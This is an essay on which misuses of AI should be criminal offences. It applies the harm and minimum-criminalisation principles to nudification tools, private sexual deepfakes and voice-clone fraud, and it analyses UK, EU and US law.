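# Which misuses of AI should be crimes? The harm principle, the minimum-criminalisation principle and their limits

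## What the two principles say and what making something a crime adds

Criminalising conduct allows the state to prosecute people for it and courts to convict and punish them. Two principles have long guided liberal thinking about when a state should do this. Under the harm principle, the case for a criminal law rests on harm to people other than the offender. Under the minimum-criminalisation principle, lawmakers should keep the criminal law small and consider the likely effects of a new offence, and the alternatives, before adding it. Legislatures now have to apply both principles to uses of AI such as committing fraud or making sexual images of others.

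Suppose a company launches an online service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Users upload pictures of classmates and colleagues who never agreed to it. A legislature has roughly four options, and by December 2026 there were current examples of each.

It can do nothing, at least until it knows more. British ministers did something like this with newer forms of abusive behaviour online when they asked for evidence before deciding on further action, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

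The law can let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow people to sue those who make or distribute sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) of them without their consent. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it stalled in the House, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reported that November. A victim who won could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which tracks the positions of members of Congress on the bill.

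Lawmakers can leave the problem to a regulator. The EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" systems since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against such images, for instance a way of detecting abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

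A legislature can also create an offence. In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance to British police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on new offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that cover nudification tools.

### What a criminal offence adds

A deepfake victim who sues normally brings a tort claim. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and tort law is a branch of civil law, which people and companies use to pursue claims against each other. Under regulatory law, a public body grants licences, issues orders and imposes civil fines without convicting anyone. Making something a crime adds several features that civil and regulatory law lack or have only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* describes most of them.

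Punishment has a different aim from compensation. An ordinary award of damages succeeds if it makes up the victim's loss, even if the defendant can easily afford it and ends up no worse off than before the wrong, whereas a criminal punishment that leaves the offender no worse off has failed. The distinction is not absolute, because civil courts sometimes award extra damages to punish, which the DEFIANCE Act would also allow.

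The heaviest punishment in most countries is prison. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, told members of the Northern Ireland Assembly that South Korea allows up to seven years for creating a sexually explicit deepfake and up to three for possessing or even watching one. Jareborg, in *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, treats imprisonment as the most intrusive response to illegal conduct that an ordinary state has, because it takes away liberty, humiliates, and can do irreparable damage to family and working life. It is much less clear that criminal fines are heavier than administrative ones. Jareborg notes that in Sweden administrative fees are often heavier than criminal fines, although the people who have to pay them have weaker procedural protection. Similarly, in AI law, a fine of 7% of worldwide turnover is a regulatory penalty, while the English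 offence of creating an intimate image without consent can be tried only in the magistrates' court, which handles less serious criminal cases. A legislature that only wants to impose a financial penalty on a company therefore does not need to create a crime.

A criminal conviction carries public condemnation that a regulator's fine lacks. A guilty verdict by itself conveys that the defendant's conduct reflects badly on them, whereas a finding that they committed a tort does so only if one knows more about the case. The conviction also leaves a criminal record. Depending on the crime and the country, people with a record can lose the vote, and professions, insurers, landlords and foreign border officials can turn them away.

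Making something a crime also puts police and prosecutors in charge of investigating it and bringing the case. Police can arrest suspects, search them, watch them and hold them for questioning. For the victim of an anonymous deepfake, these powers may matter more than the sentence, because the victim can't sue without first finding out who is responsible. But the victim loses control of the case, since prosecutors can drop it when the victim wants to pursue it or continue when the victim wants to stop. Prosecutors must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in most civil cases the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal case against a particular wrongdoer can therefore be harder to win than a civil one, though more is at stake.

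Making something a crime also does harm, and Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that much of it falls outside the sentence. Suspects suffer from investigations that come to nothing, and offenders' families suffer too. Someone can lose a job because of a criminal record even if the court imposes no punishment. Some of the harm comes before anyone has committed an offence, because cautious people give up lawful things that look too much like the prohibited one. The maker of an ordinary photo editor, for example, might drop a harmless feature. Edwards calls the criminal law clumsy because those who create an offence can be nearly sure that it will hurt some people who do not deserve it, but have little control over which people. If that is right, a new offence needs a substantial benefit to set against the damage. The harm principle is the best-known account of what that benefit has to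 be.

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that preventing harm to others is "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over members of a civilised community against their will. This limit applies to criminal penalties, every other kind of legal compulsion, and even the pressure of public opinion. Mill thought that once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, it is open to discussion whether interfering would do more good than harm, so the principle does not require society to step in whenever there is harm.

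In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a weaker version of the harm principle, and a narrower one, since it covers only criminal law. On his version, it is "always a good reason in support of penal legislation" that the legislation would effectively prevent harm to people other than the actor, where "harm" means a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. This is weaker because preventing harm is only one good reason among others. Feinberg accepted at least one more, preventing serious offence, by which he meant things like disgust and shock.

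This difference means that two legislators who agree on every fact can both invoke "the harm principle" and vote differently. Suppose an artist uses an image generator to make revolting scenes with no real person in them, and shows them on a screen at a bus stop. Passers-by feel sick, but nobody's interests suffer. Mill's wording rules out forcing the artist to stop, whether by a criminal law, a regulator's order or an organised campaign of shaming. (Mill made an exception for public indecency later in the book, and it is not obvious how the principle as worded leaves room for it.) Feinberg's harm principle neither supports nor blocks a criminal law here, and the offence principle might supply a reason for one. His harm principle has no bearing on the shaming campaign.

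In Feinberg's version of the harm principle, preventing harm is a good reason for a criminal law only if no other means would be "equally effective at no greater cost to other values". This version therefore already includes the comparison with lawsuits and regulation. A minister who proves that deepfakes do terrible harm, and that a new offence would reduce it, must also show that a civil claim or a duty on providers would be less effective or would do more damage to other values.

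### Harmful conduct and harm prevention

There is a further ambiguity, and it matters more in practice. One can read the harm principle as being about the conduct (is it harmful?) or about the law (would it prevent harm?). Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, show that Mill, Feinberg and many of their successors slide from one reading to the other, and they separate the two:

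- The Harmful Conduct Principle: there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it.
- The Harm Prevention Principle: there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others.

Their main example is drink-driving. English law has one offence of driving while unfit through drink or drugs, and another of driving with more than a prescribed amount of alcohol in one's breath, blood or urine. Three hypothetical drivers are all over the limit. Ana's reactions have slowed. Ben's have not, but he has no way of knowing that. Carla has taken tests and knows that this much alcohol does not affect her driving.

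The Harmful Conduct Principle clearly covers Ana, who is dangerous. It also covers Ben, who is like someone taking a blind corner on the wrong side of a road that happens to be empty. He endangered nobody, but he took an unjustified risk of doing so. Carla neither endangers anyone nor takes a risk of doing so. Lawyers sometimes classify driving like Carla's as "abstract endangerment", a label for offences that need no proof that anyone was at risk in the particular case. Duff and Marshall reply that the label only hides the difficulty, since Carla does not endanger anyone, abstractly or otherwise. The Harmful Conduct Principle therefore cannot explain why the law would convict her.

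The Harm Prevention Principle can justify convicting Carla under a fixed limit. Such a limit is easier to prove than unfitness and probably deters more people, so it may well prevent more deaths for the same effort. But this justification looks too easy. A conviction condemns Carla as a wrongdoer, and the fact that convicting her would help to prevent crashes does not make her one.

Duff and Marshall's answer begins with regulation. If the aim is fewer deaths on the road, advice alone will not achieve it, because some drivers ignore advice, many overrate their own skill, and even careful ones disagree about how much is safe to drink. A binding limit settles how much drivers may drink, so there is good reason to have one, although it will restrict some people who would have been safe without it. The question of how to respond to people who break the rule comes only after that. Citizens ought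 to obey a rule that the state has legitimately made for an aim they should share, so breaking it is a wrong against the public, and that gives the state a reason to make it a crime. The reason is not conclusive, because another response may work better.

The law could let expert drivers like Carla take a test to earn a higher limit. But an equally safe driver who skipped the test and drove at the higher speed would still be breaking a rule without endangering anyone, so any workable scheme will catch some harmless people.

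The weak point in this argument seems to be the step from "the rule was legitimate" to "breaking it deserves public condemnation". Plenty of people break sensible rules harmlessly, and it is not obvious that a criminal court should deal with all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different defence, which does not need that step. Someone who keeps a gun safely on the wall because it looks nice could easily have done without it. If the state let safe owners off, other people would keep guns in the mistaken belief that they too were safe, and some of those mistakes would be fatal. Perhaps the safe owner then has no valid complaint about being punished. This defence works well for guns and alcohol limits, but less well the more a person gives up by obeying.

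Conduct can also satisfy the harmful conduct principle without satisfying the harm prevention principle, since the fact that it is harmful is little evidence that a law against it will help. Duff and Marshall suggest that whatever can be criminalised as harmful conduct can in principle be criminalised as harm prevention too, provided that the criminal law has some deterrent effect. The encyclopedia's discussion of drugs is a reason for caution about this claim. Even if using a drug is harmful, a ban can hand production to gangs, keep users away from doctors and leave them with criminal records that ruin their prospects, and so do more harm than it prevents.

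Someone who uses AI to make a sexual image of a colleague without consent is in Ana's position. A company looks more like Carla if it sells an image generator without the safeguards that the EU requires, but only to a few customers whom it has vetted and has every reason to trust. A legislature that wants to punish that company will need the Harm Prevention Principle and the extra argument about wrongdoing that the principle requires.

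Edwards's distinctions produce 24 possible harm principles, by Duff and Marshall's count. The principles differ, among other things, in whether preventing harm is a necessary condition of a criminal law or just one reason for it, and in whether harm to the offender counts.

### Ashworth's principle

The minimum-criminalisation principle comes from the English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who writes in a passage of *Principles of Criminal Law* quoted by Jareborg that "the ambit of the criminal law should be kept to a minimum". Ashworth qualifies this by saying that the aim is more to reserve the criminal law for protecting individual autonomy, and the social arrangements people need to exercise that autonomy, than to make the criminal law as small as possible. Even if criminalising some conduct seems justified in theory, lawmakers should not do so until they have assessed the offence's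 probable impact, its efficacy, its side-effects, and whether other forms of regulation and control could deal with the problem.

This overlaps with the second half of Feinberg's principle but is more demanding in one respect. If a licensing scheme would stop nine in ten of the abusive images that a new offence would stop, without a single arrest, Feinberg's condition would not count against the offence, because licensing is not *equally* effective. A lawmaker who follows Ashworth would still have to weigh the remaining tenth against the arrests, criminal records and mistakes that the offence would bring. But Ashworth does not require lawmakers to wait until milder options have been tried and have failed, as the stricter idea of criminal law as a last resort seems to.

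### Three actors, and the order of the questions

"Misuse of AI" can refer to the conduct of people or companies in at least three roles. The user asks for the harmful output. The supplier offers a tool that produces it, such as a nudification app. The developer builds the underlying model, which may have thousands of other uses. One company can be both supplier and developer. Existing laws apply to different roles. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers users. As Bailie explains, it makes it a crime in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offences in the Home Office guidance cover those who make or supply the tools. The EU's safeguard requirement applies to providers of AI systems, some of whom develop their own models, although the ban that Jarovsky quotes also covers the use of a prohibited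 system.

The harm principle fits the user most easily. Between the supplier or developer and the victim there is always another person's choice, which makes the harm *remote*: it happens only if someone else decides to do wrong. An argument that justifies punishing the user does not automatically carry over to the others, so a legislature should settle whose conduct it has in mind before it weighs anything else. It can then take the questions in roughly this order, and a clear answer to an early one may make the rest unnecessary:

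1. Does this use of AI set back someone's interests, and does it wrong them?
2. Does an existing crime, such as fraud, already cover it?
3. If the target is a tool and not a use, what lawful uses would a ban take away, and what must the supplier or developer have known or intended?
4. Would a right to sue, or a regulator, prevent as much of the harm at a lower cost?
5. Does the harm come from single acts, or only from a great many acts together?
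6. Is there a person who can fairly answer for it?
7. How narrowly can the legislature write the offence, and how will it find out whether the offence works?

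## Deciding whether a use of AI harms and wrongs someone

People call a use of AI harmful when it leaves someone worse off, but also when they simply find it vile. Feinberg's definition of harm, a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them, keeps the two apart. A lawmaker can apply it in four steps:

1. Name the interest at stake and the person who has it.
2. Show how the conduct sets that interest back.
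3. Show that the setback wrongs the person.
4. Set aside anything that is only offence or distaste.

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, so that they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He distinguishes two kinds of interest. "Welfare interests" are interests in things that almost any plan of life depends on, such as health and enough money, and people have them whether or not they want those things. "Ulterior interests" come from a person's own long-term aims, such as writing a book or raising a family. A wish alone does not create an interest. Football fans may badly want their team to win, but if they have not bet on the match, a defeat usually only spoils their mood.

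A person can suffer a setback without knowing it. Feinberg thought that someone who spreads a libel about a stranger in a distant part of the country harms the stranger's interest in a good reputation, even if the stranger never hears of it.

People often suffer setbacks without being wronged. A translation agency that switches to AI and halves its prices may ruin a rival, but the rival had no right to keep its customers. The same loss would be harm in Feinberg's sense if the agency had won those customers with forged reviews.

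Offence, like the disgust of the passers-by at the bus stop, does not set back people's interests. In *Social Philosophy*, Feinberg was reluctant to let the law act on offence because people take genuine offence at harmless things, from advertisements to idle chatter. He accepted an offence principle because of cases like a lurid sexual billboard in Times Square, which people coming out of the subway can hardly avoid seeing. But he thought the law should act only on material likely to offend almost everybody, not just a majority or an interest group. An image that stays on one person's laptop cannot meet that condition, since nobody else sees it.

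Conduct can pass all four steps and still be something the law should allow, since driving, surgery and journalism all put other people's interests at risk. *Harm to Others* gives Feinberg's rules for weighing such risks. The graver a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before the law may step in. A lawmaker also has to weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of "clear and present danger". The rules give no numbers, but they help a lawmaker see which facts matter.

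### A cloned voice and a satirical fake

Suppose a man clones a teenager's voice from clips she has posted online. He rings her father and plays a recording in which the cloned voice sobs that kidnappers are holding her, and the father pays £5,000. Feinberg thinks a loving parent has a personal stake in a child's well-being, so anyone who maims the child harms the parent too. The caller exploits that stake but doesn't set it back, because the daughter is safe at school. The harm to the father lies in his hour of terror and the loss of his money, in which he has a welfare interest.

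The caller wronged the father. His agreement to pay does not change this, because the caller got it through lies and threats. The harm was serious and likely, and the conduct had no value to weigh against it. The Harmful Conduct Principle would still apply if the father had hung up without believing the caller, because the caller tried to cause the harm and risked causing it. It is harder to say whether the caller also wronged the daughter by using her voice, and the discussion of the private deepfake returns to this question.

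Suppose a comedian generates a video in which the finance minister sings a sea shanty while shovelling banknotes into a furnace. The title makes it obvious that this is a joke. The minister is furious and some supporters are disgusted. The minister may also lose votes, which could set back an ulterior interest in staying in office. But a minister has no right to the good opinion of voters who find the joke apt, so losing their votes would not wrong the minister. The only remaining ground for criminalising the video is offence, and the value of being able to ridicule people in power weighs heavily against doing so.

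The minister's fury cannot settle the matter. *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) explains why in its discussion of privacy. If feeling violated were enough to show that a fake had infringed someone's rights, the same test would count against unflattering biopics and much journalism and satire. Feelings also vary so much that some people might mind a biopic more than a pornographic fake.

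Small changes to a case can reverse the conclusion. A believable clip of the minister admitting to a bribe, released the night before an election, deceives voters and damages the minister's reputation with a falsehood. Sexual ridicule is harder to judge. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) discusses a 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel that showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half-dressed, with an armband resembling a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband a fair, if vile, attack because it commented on her politics. The nudity had nothing to do with anything she had said or done, and this kind of attack is used disproportionately against women.

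Keren-Paz argues that sexual fakes do harm even when viewers know that they are fake. The evidence for this is mixed. Shaked became a minister a few months after a sexual fake of her circulated. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub ended up in hospital with palpitations and anxiety after one of her went viral, and afterwards censored what she posted. Ayyub knew that the body was not hers, but the strangers who harassed her may not have known. Keren-Paz also cites a study in which people judged labelled deepfakes to be harmful and blameworthy, but this is evidence about public opinion more than about harm. Still, Ayyub was distressed even though she was not deceived, so a label would not obviously have spared her.

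### A sexual deepfake that nobody discovers

*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses a purer case, which the philosopher Carl Öhman devised in 2020. A man feeds photographs that a woman has posted publicly into a program and makes a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that nobody else, including the woman, can ever see the video or learn that it exists. Öhman expects most people to think that the man does something wrong. But it is hard to say which of her interests he sets back, since her reputation, work and peace of mind are unaffected.

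The legal scholars McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, argue that creating such deepfakes should be a crime in itself. They call it "the new voyeurism", a description they develop in *The ‘new voyeurism’* (2025). In most countries, a man who hides a camera in a changing room commits an offence even if he never shows anyone the film, and a deepfake lets him get something similar without going near the woman. The comparison describes what the maker gains better than what the woman loses, because a hidden camera records her actual body, which she had kept from him, whereas the maker of a deepfake learns nothing about her.

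McGlynn and Toparlak also argue that the image is a threat, because anyone who has the file can share it in seconds and a hacker can steal it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 91% of the women asked thought that deepfaking was a threat to women's safety. The threat of sharing explains why a woman who finds out about such a video suffers even if nobody has shared it, but not the harm to a woman who never finds out. She may well fear that someone could make a video of her, but she would fear that just as much if this particular man had not made one.

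They reject the claim that a private deepfake is only a sexual fantasy, because a fantasy leaves no file behind. They also see no reason to rank men's interest in fantasy above women's sexual autonomy. This is persuasive if making the video infringes the woman's autonomy, but that is the point in dispute.

Graham's *Fake Images, Real Harm* (2025) makes a similar case for New Zealand and gives a fuller account of the harm. Victims of image-based sexual abuse report depression, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Some lose jobs or withdraw from friends, and many live in fear that a removed image will reappear. Deepfakes also harm a second victim, the performer whose body appears under another woman's face, and repeated exposure to a fake may distort the depicted person's own memories. The harm is also collective, because women leave public life online. The actor Jenna Ortega, for example,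 left Twitter after seeing sexual fakes of herself.

Nearly all of this follows from someone sharing an image or from the victim learning of it. Much of the research also concerns real photographs. In *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Fedorczyk acknowledges that the cited studies of psychological harm are not specifically about deepfakes, but finds "little doubt" that creating and disseminating them should be criminal. The evidence makes that conclusion easy to accept for dissemination, but creation without dissemination needs a separate argument. Graham provides one by arguing that a breach of someone's sexual autonomy, dignity or privacy is a serious harm in itself.

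Others doubt this. Story and Jenkins, philosophers who think that sharing sexual deepfakes violates a right, say it is "not obvious" that someone who makes one and carefully keeps it private does anything inherently wrong. Sturino, who works within a broadly Millian framework, leaves the question open. Keren-Paz would not let the woman depicted sue over a fake made for the maker's own use, though there might be liability if she learned of it. A legislature that followed Keren-Paz on tort and McGlynn and Toparlak on crime could imprison a man for something his victim could not sue him for. That would be consistent, since tort law mainly compensates losses and she has none, but it would be an unusual result for anyone who wants criminal law to cover less than tort law.

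Some critics also worry about side-effects. Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University, objects to conflating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) warns that treating it as sexual violence could increase the surveillance and prosecution of racialised and marginalised men and keep widening the concept of sex crime. Ashworth wants lawmakers to weigh reasons of this kind. They bear more on whether an offence is worth having than on whether the man harmed anyone.

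Outside the thought experiment, no file is perfectly safe, and under Feinberg's weighing rules the risk of a leak counts fairly clearly against making the video. A leak would do grave harm that is nearly impossible to undo. The chance that any one private file will leak is probably low, and hard to estimate, but even a small chance of grave harm is enough to count against conduct of so little value. Making the video has little value unless one puts a very high value on this way of having a fantasy. The ordinary maker is like Ben, the drink-driver who hurt nobody but took a risk that he had no right to take. This seems the most secure argument for a creation offence, because it needs no new theory of harm.

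The argument from risk covers fewer cases than its supporters may want. The risk comes from keeping the file, so a man who makes the video on an offline computer, watches it once and wipes it has taken hardly any risk. His case is closer to that of Carla, the expert driver. Anyone who thinks he has still done something seriously wrong needs a reason other than risk.

### Wrongs that harm nobody

Kirkpatrick finds that reason in wrongs that leave nobody worse off. The standard example is a harmless trespass. In the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's version, a stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in the bed and leaves no trace. The stranger has wronged the owner even though the owner has lost nothing. Kirkpatrick follows another philosopher, David Owens, in explaining this by an interest in authority. It matters to people that they decide who may come in, whatever a visitor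 does to the house.

Kirkpatrick argues that people have the same kind of interest in deciding who does what with their face, voice and other identifying features. On this view, the interest grounds a right against "algorithmic conscription", which means using those features to generate performances the person never gave. If someone who is owed £50 steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly £50, the debtor is no poorer than they should be, but the forger has made a decision that was the debtor's to make. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake can likewise wrong a pornographic actor, even if it copies, frame by frame, a scene the actor performed and released.

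The right does not stop anyone from showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting a celebrity, drawing a crude caricature of a politician or fantasising over a yearbook picture. A painter uses their own skill to interpret the subject, and a fantasy stays in the mind, whereas a deepfake processes the subject's features to simulate their presence.

This would explain why the extortionist wronged the daughter as well as the father, but the explanation no longer depends on the content being sexual. The comedian's video uses the minister's face in the way Kirkpatrick objects to, and the joke title makes no difference, since on this view admitting to a forgery does not excuse it. So if the right is strong enough to justify punishing the private sexual video, it also counts against the satire, unless the sexual content or the value of political speech distinguishes the two. The right also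 depends, oddly, on how the image is made. A man who paints a photorealistic nude of a colleague by hand does not violate it, though the colleague might see no difference.

Kirkpatrick concedes that people's intuitions about private deepfakes have reached a stalemate, and offers the theory to those who already think such deepfakes are wrong. This makes the theory much less useful to lawmakers, who have to justify a possible prison sentence to people who don't think so.

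Even if the careful maker has wronged the woman, it does not follow that the state may punish him. Tadros (2011) concludes that the criminal law should rest on both harm and interference with a person's sovereignty, roughly their authority over their own life. Harm alone cannot explain why the law may protect acts of self-sacrifice. If a man decides out of a sense of duty to give his savings to a stranger, and a friend secretly cancels the transfer, the friend has left him richer but overridden his decision. Feinberg could not easily reply that the friend set back the man's interest in helping, because Feinberg accepts that people who give from justice or charity can be sacrificing their own interests.

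Sovereignty alone is no better a test. If the law could prevent harm only where someone interferes with a sovereign person, it would be hard to explain why it should protect people who lack the capacity to govern their own lives, such as infants. Some critics of the harm principle would nevertheless rely on sovereignty alone. According to *Sovereignty and Consent* (Wall 2023), they argue that defenders of the principle already use personal sovereignty to determine how it applies, so the concept of harm is unnecessary.

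A sovereignty theory still doesn't settle the case of the private deepfake. Bodies and houses have boundaries, but it is less clear where a person's authority over their likeness ends, because the likeness also exists in other people's photographs and memories.

A defender of Feinberg might avoid a second principle by widening the list of interests. The distant libel shows that the woman could be harmed without ever finding out. But the libel changes what other people think of its victim, while the private video changes nothing outside one man's room. The defender cannot rely on her wishes either, because wanting something does not by itself give a person a stake in it, and many people have no settled aim concerning secret images of themselves. The new interest would have to be a welfare interest that everyone has in controlling how others depict them sexually. Graham in effect accepts such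 an interest by treating the breach of autonomy as a harm in itself.

Normally the setback and the wrong are separate findings, and each is a check on the other. If we accept that the setback can consist in the wrong itself, anyone who can persuade a legislature that a right exists no longer has to show a separate setback. A devout person could claim an interest in nobody mocking their god in private, and a classmate could claim an interest in not featuring in anyone's fantasies. The weighing rules also become hard to use, since there are no effects from which to judge how large the setback is.

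*The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) describes how far such widening can go. When Chicago neighbourhoods voted in the late 1990s to close their liquor stores and bars, supporters talked about harm where earlier campaigners would have talked about morals. Once both sides of a dispute can claim to be preventing harm, the harm principle no longer settles it.

The definition of harm could be widened less. Feinberg discussed a man who tortures animals to death, alone, on a remote ranch. He preferred to count this as harm to the animals instead of punishing it as mere immorality. But he admitted only one interest, in freedom from cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain, because he did not want to condemn every use of animals. A lawmaker could likewise admit only an interest in deciding who makes realistic sexual images of one's body. That interest would not cover satire or haircuts,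 and protecting it would fit well with the law of voyeurism. Unlike the tortured animals, however, the woman feels nothing, so the reason for protecting her has to come from a judgement about sexual autonomy, which the definition of harm does not supply.

The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute did not change the definition of harm. They considered the rape of an unconscious victim who suffers no injury and never learns of it. They thought this was a grave wrong, and that punishing it satisfies the harm principle because people would be worse off if the law allowed it. This argument applies the Harm Prevention Principle, and McGlynn and Toparlak's evidence is more useful here. If the law permitted private sexual deepfakes, women would know that any acquaintance might lawfully be making them. The fear this would cause is a poor reason for blaming one undiscovered maker, but it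 can count in favour of a general rule.

It's unclear how much a rule would reassure anyone, since the police can't do much about a video that nobody knows of. A conviction also condemns the maker, so the state would still have to show that he wronged the woman. The best case for punishing the careful maker therefore seems to use something like Kirkpatrick's theory to show that he wronged her, and what would happen if the law allowed such videos to show the harm.

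### What England and Wales decided

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended that merely making an intimate image should not be a crime. In April 2024 the government proposed making it an offence, but only if the maker meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or was seeking sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that motives are hard to prove and make no difference to the harm.

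Parliament went further than the proposal. The creation and request offences in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 6 February 2026, after a controversy over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, had prompted the government to act, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note. To convict someone of creating an image, the prosecution has to prove that:

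- the defendant intentionally created an image that appears to be a photograph or film of another person, and appears to show an adult in an intimate state;
- that person did not consent; and
- the defendant did not reasonably believe that they consented.

Nothing in this list concerns motive, sharing or distress, so the man in Öhman's case commits the offence even if he wipes the file at once. The offence depends on how the image looks, so Parliament did not adopt Kirkpatrick's distinction between methods. It covers a realistic handmade composite but not an AI-generated cartoon. It also excludes edits to an existing photograph that reveal nothing intimate beyond what the original showed.

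A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse". The Act does not define the term. A satirist who made a realistic sexual fake of a politician would probably have to rely on this defence. Within two years of the offence coming into force, ministers must publish a review of how the defence is working.

The request offence goes further. It covers a post addressed to nobody in particular, and accepting someone else's offer to make an image can count as a request. The person who asks is guilty even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the recipient is. In one respect this offence is easier to justify than the creation offence, even though there may be no image. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a colleague has already involved another person, and has given up the secrecy that made Öhman's case difficult.

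Both offences carry up to six months in prison, a fine or both. The maximum would rise to 51 weeks if ministers brought a dormant sentencing provision into force. Prosecutors must bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. The court can also take away the image and the phone or computer that holds it, according to the explanatory note to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026.

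Feinberg warned that a state that wants to deter private immorality must be able to look into people's locked rooms. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that the police will get involved only if the image comes to light. That is reassuring about searches, but the police may still find a hidden video on a phone they seized for another reason. To prove that the woman did not consent, they will usually have to ask her, which tells her about a video she might never have discovered. If they say nothing, they spare her that knowledge but decide for her whether she would have wanted to know.

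## Checking whether existing crimes already cover it: fraud made with AI

The man who cloned a teenager's voice and took £5,000 from her father harmed and wronged the father, so the harm principle supports making what he did a crime. But it may be a crime already, in which case a new offence needs some other justification. A lawmaker can find out with a gap test:

1. Write out the elements of the closest existing offence, which are the things the prosecution has to prove.
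2. Put the AI system in place of the step that a person used to carry out.
3. Check whether the new facts still satisfy every element.
4. If they don't, check whether the same element would fail without AI.

If a human impersonator could carry out the same deception without committing a crime, the gap is in the general offence, and a new offence limited to AI would close only part of it.

### Fraud by false representation

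The UK Parliament's Fraud Act 2006 applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits fraud by false representation, which carries up to ten years in prison, if they:

- make a representation that is untrue or misleading;
- know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading;
- act dishonestly; and
- intend, by making it, to gain money or other property for themselves or someone else, or to make another person lose some or risk losing it.

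The caller's story about kidnappers was untrue, he knew it, and he told it to get money. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance *Fraud Act 2006*, a jury assesses dishonesty by deciding first what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The caller's conduct was plainly dishonest by that test. None of these elements depends on whether he imitated the daughter himself or had a model do it, so there is no gap in the law. Because he also made threats, he probably committed the older offence of blackmail.

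He would be guilty even if the father had hung up. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act say that the gain or loss does not have to happen, and the CPS adds that it makes no difference whether anyone believes the lie. The notes give mass phishing emails as an example. This fits the Harmful Conduct Principle.

The lie doesn't have to reach a human either. Under the Act, someone can make a representation by submitting it to a system that receives or responds to communications, "with or without human intervention". The Home Office had chip-and-PIN machines in mind, and the CPS mentions voice-activated phone lines and supermarket websites. A deepfake that gets a fraudster past a bank's automated identity check would also count.

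Technology once opened a gap in English fraud law. Before the Fraud Act 2006, prosecutors had to show that the deception had worked on the victim's mind, for example that a shop would not have handed over the goods without it. *The Fraud Act 2006: Has It Had Any Impact?* explains that this became increasingly difficult once people began paying by card, through machines and over the internet. Parliament chose to define fraud by what the offender does and intends, rather than add a separate offence of deceiving machines. Twenty years later, that definition covers fraud committed with cloned voices without amendment.

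The Act also reaches people who have not yet contacted a victim. Having an article for use in fraud carries up to five years in prison, and making or supplying one carries up to ten. "Article" includes programs and data. The prosecution must show that the person who had the article intended someone to use it for fraud, but need not identify a particular fraud. Police could therefore arrest a man who has loaded a cloned voice and a list of phone numbers into a calling program before he rings anyone.

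For suppliers, a lot depends on what the product is for. According to the CPS, someone who writes software to send phishing emails is guilty if they know that this is its purpose, even if they don't care whether the buyer ever uses it. But the maker of something with innocent uses, like a credit card reader, commits no offence unless they intend a dishonest use. The developer of a general-purpose language model is normally in the card-reader maker's position. (Whether offences aimed at tools are justified at all is a separate question.)

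Under the Act, "gain" and "loss" mean only money or other property, so someone who imitates a minister's voice purely to learn what the cabinet is planning does not commit fraud. That gap might be worth closing, but it fails the fourth step of the test because a talented impressionist would escape in the same way. The CPS also tells prosecutors that not every advertising puff should lead to a conviction, which applies equally to a puff that a model wrote. It says civil proceedings or advertising regulation may suit some cases better.

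### Wire fraud in the United States, and a contrast from Singapore

The nearest US federal offence is wire fraud. The prosecution must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception that would matter to the victim's decision, intended to defraud, and sent or caused someone to send an interstate or foreign electronic communication to carry it out. The scheme does not have to succeed. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank or involves disaster relief.

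The English offence centres on the lie, whereas the American offence requires a scheme and a transmission, and prosecutors can charge each transmission separately. For most AI-made fraud, the result is the same under both. A scammer who tells a model to send messages causes their transmission, and the American statute does not require that a person composed them.

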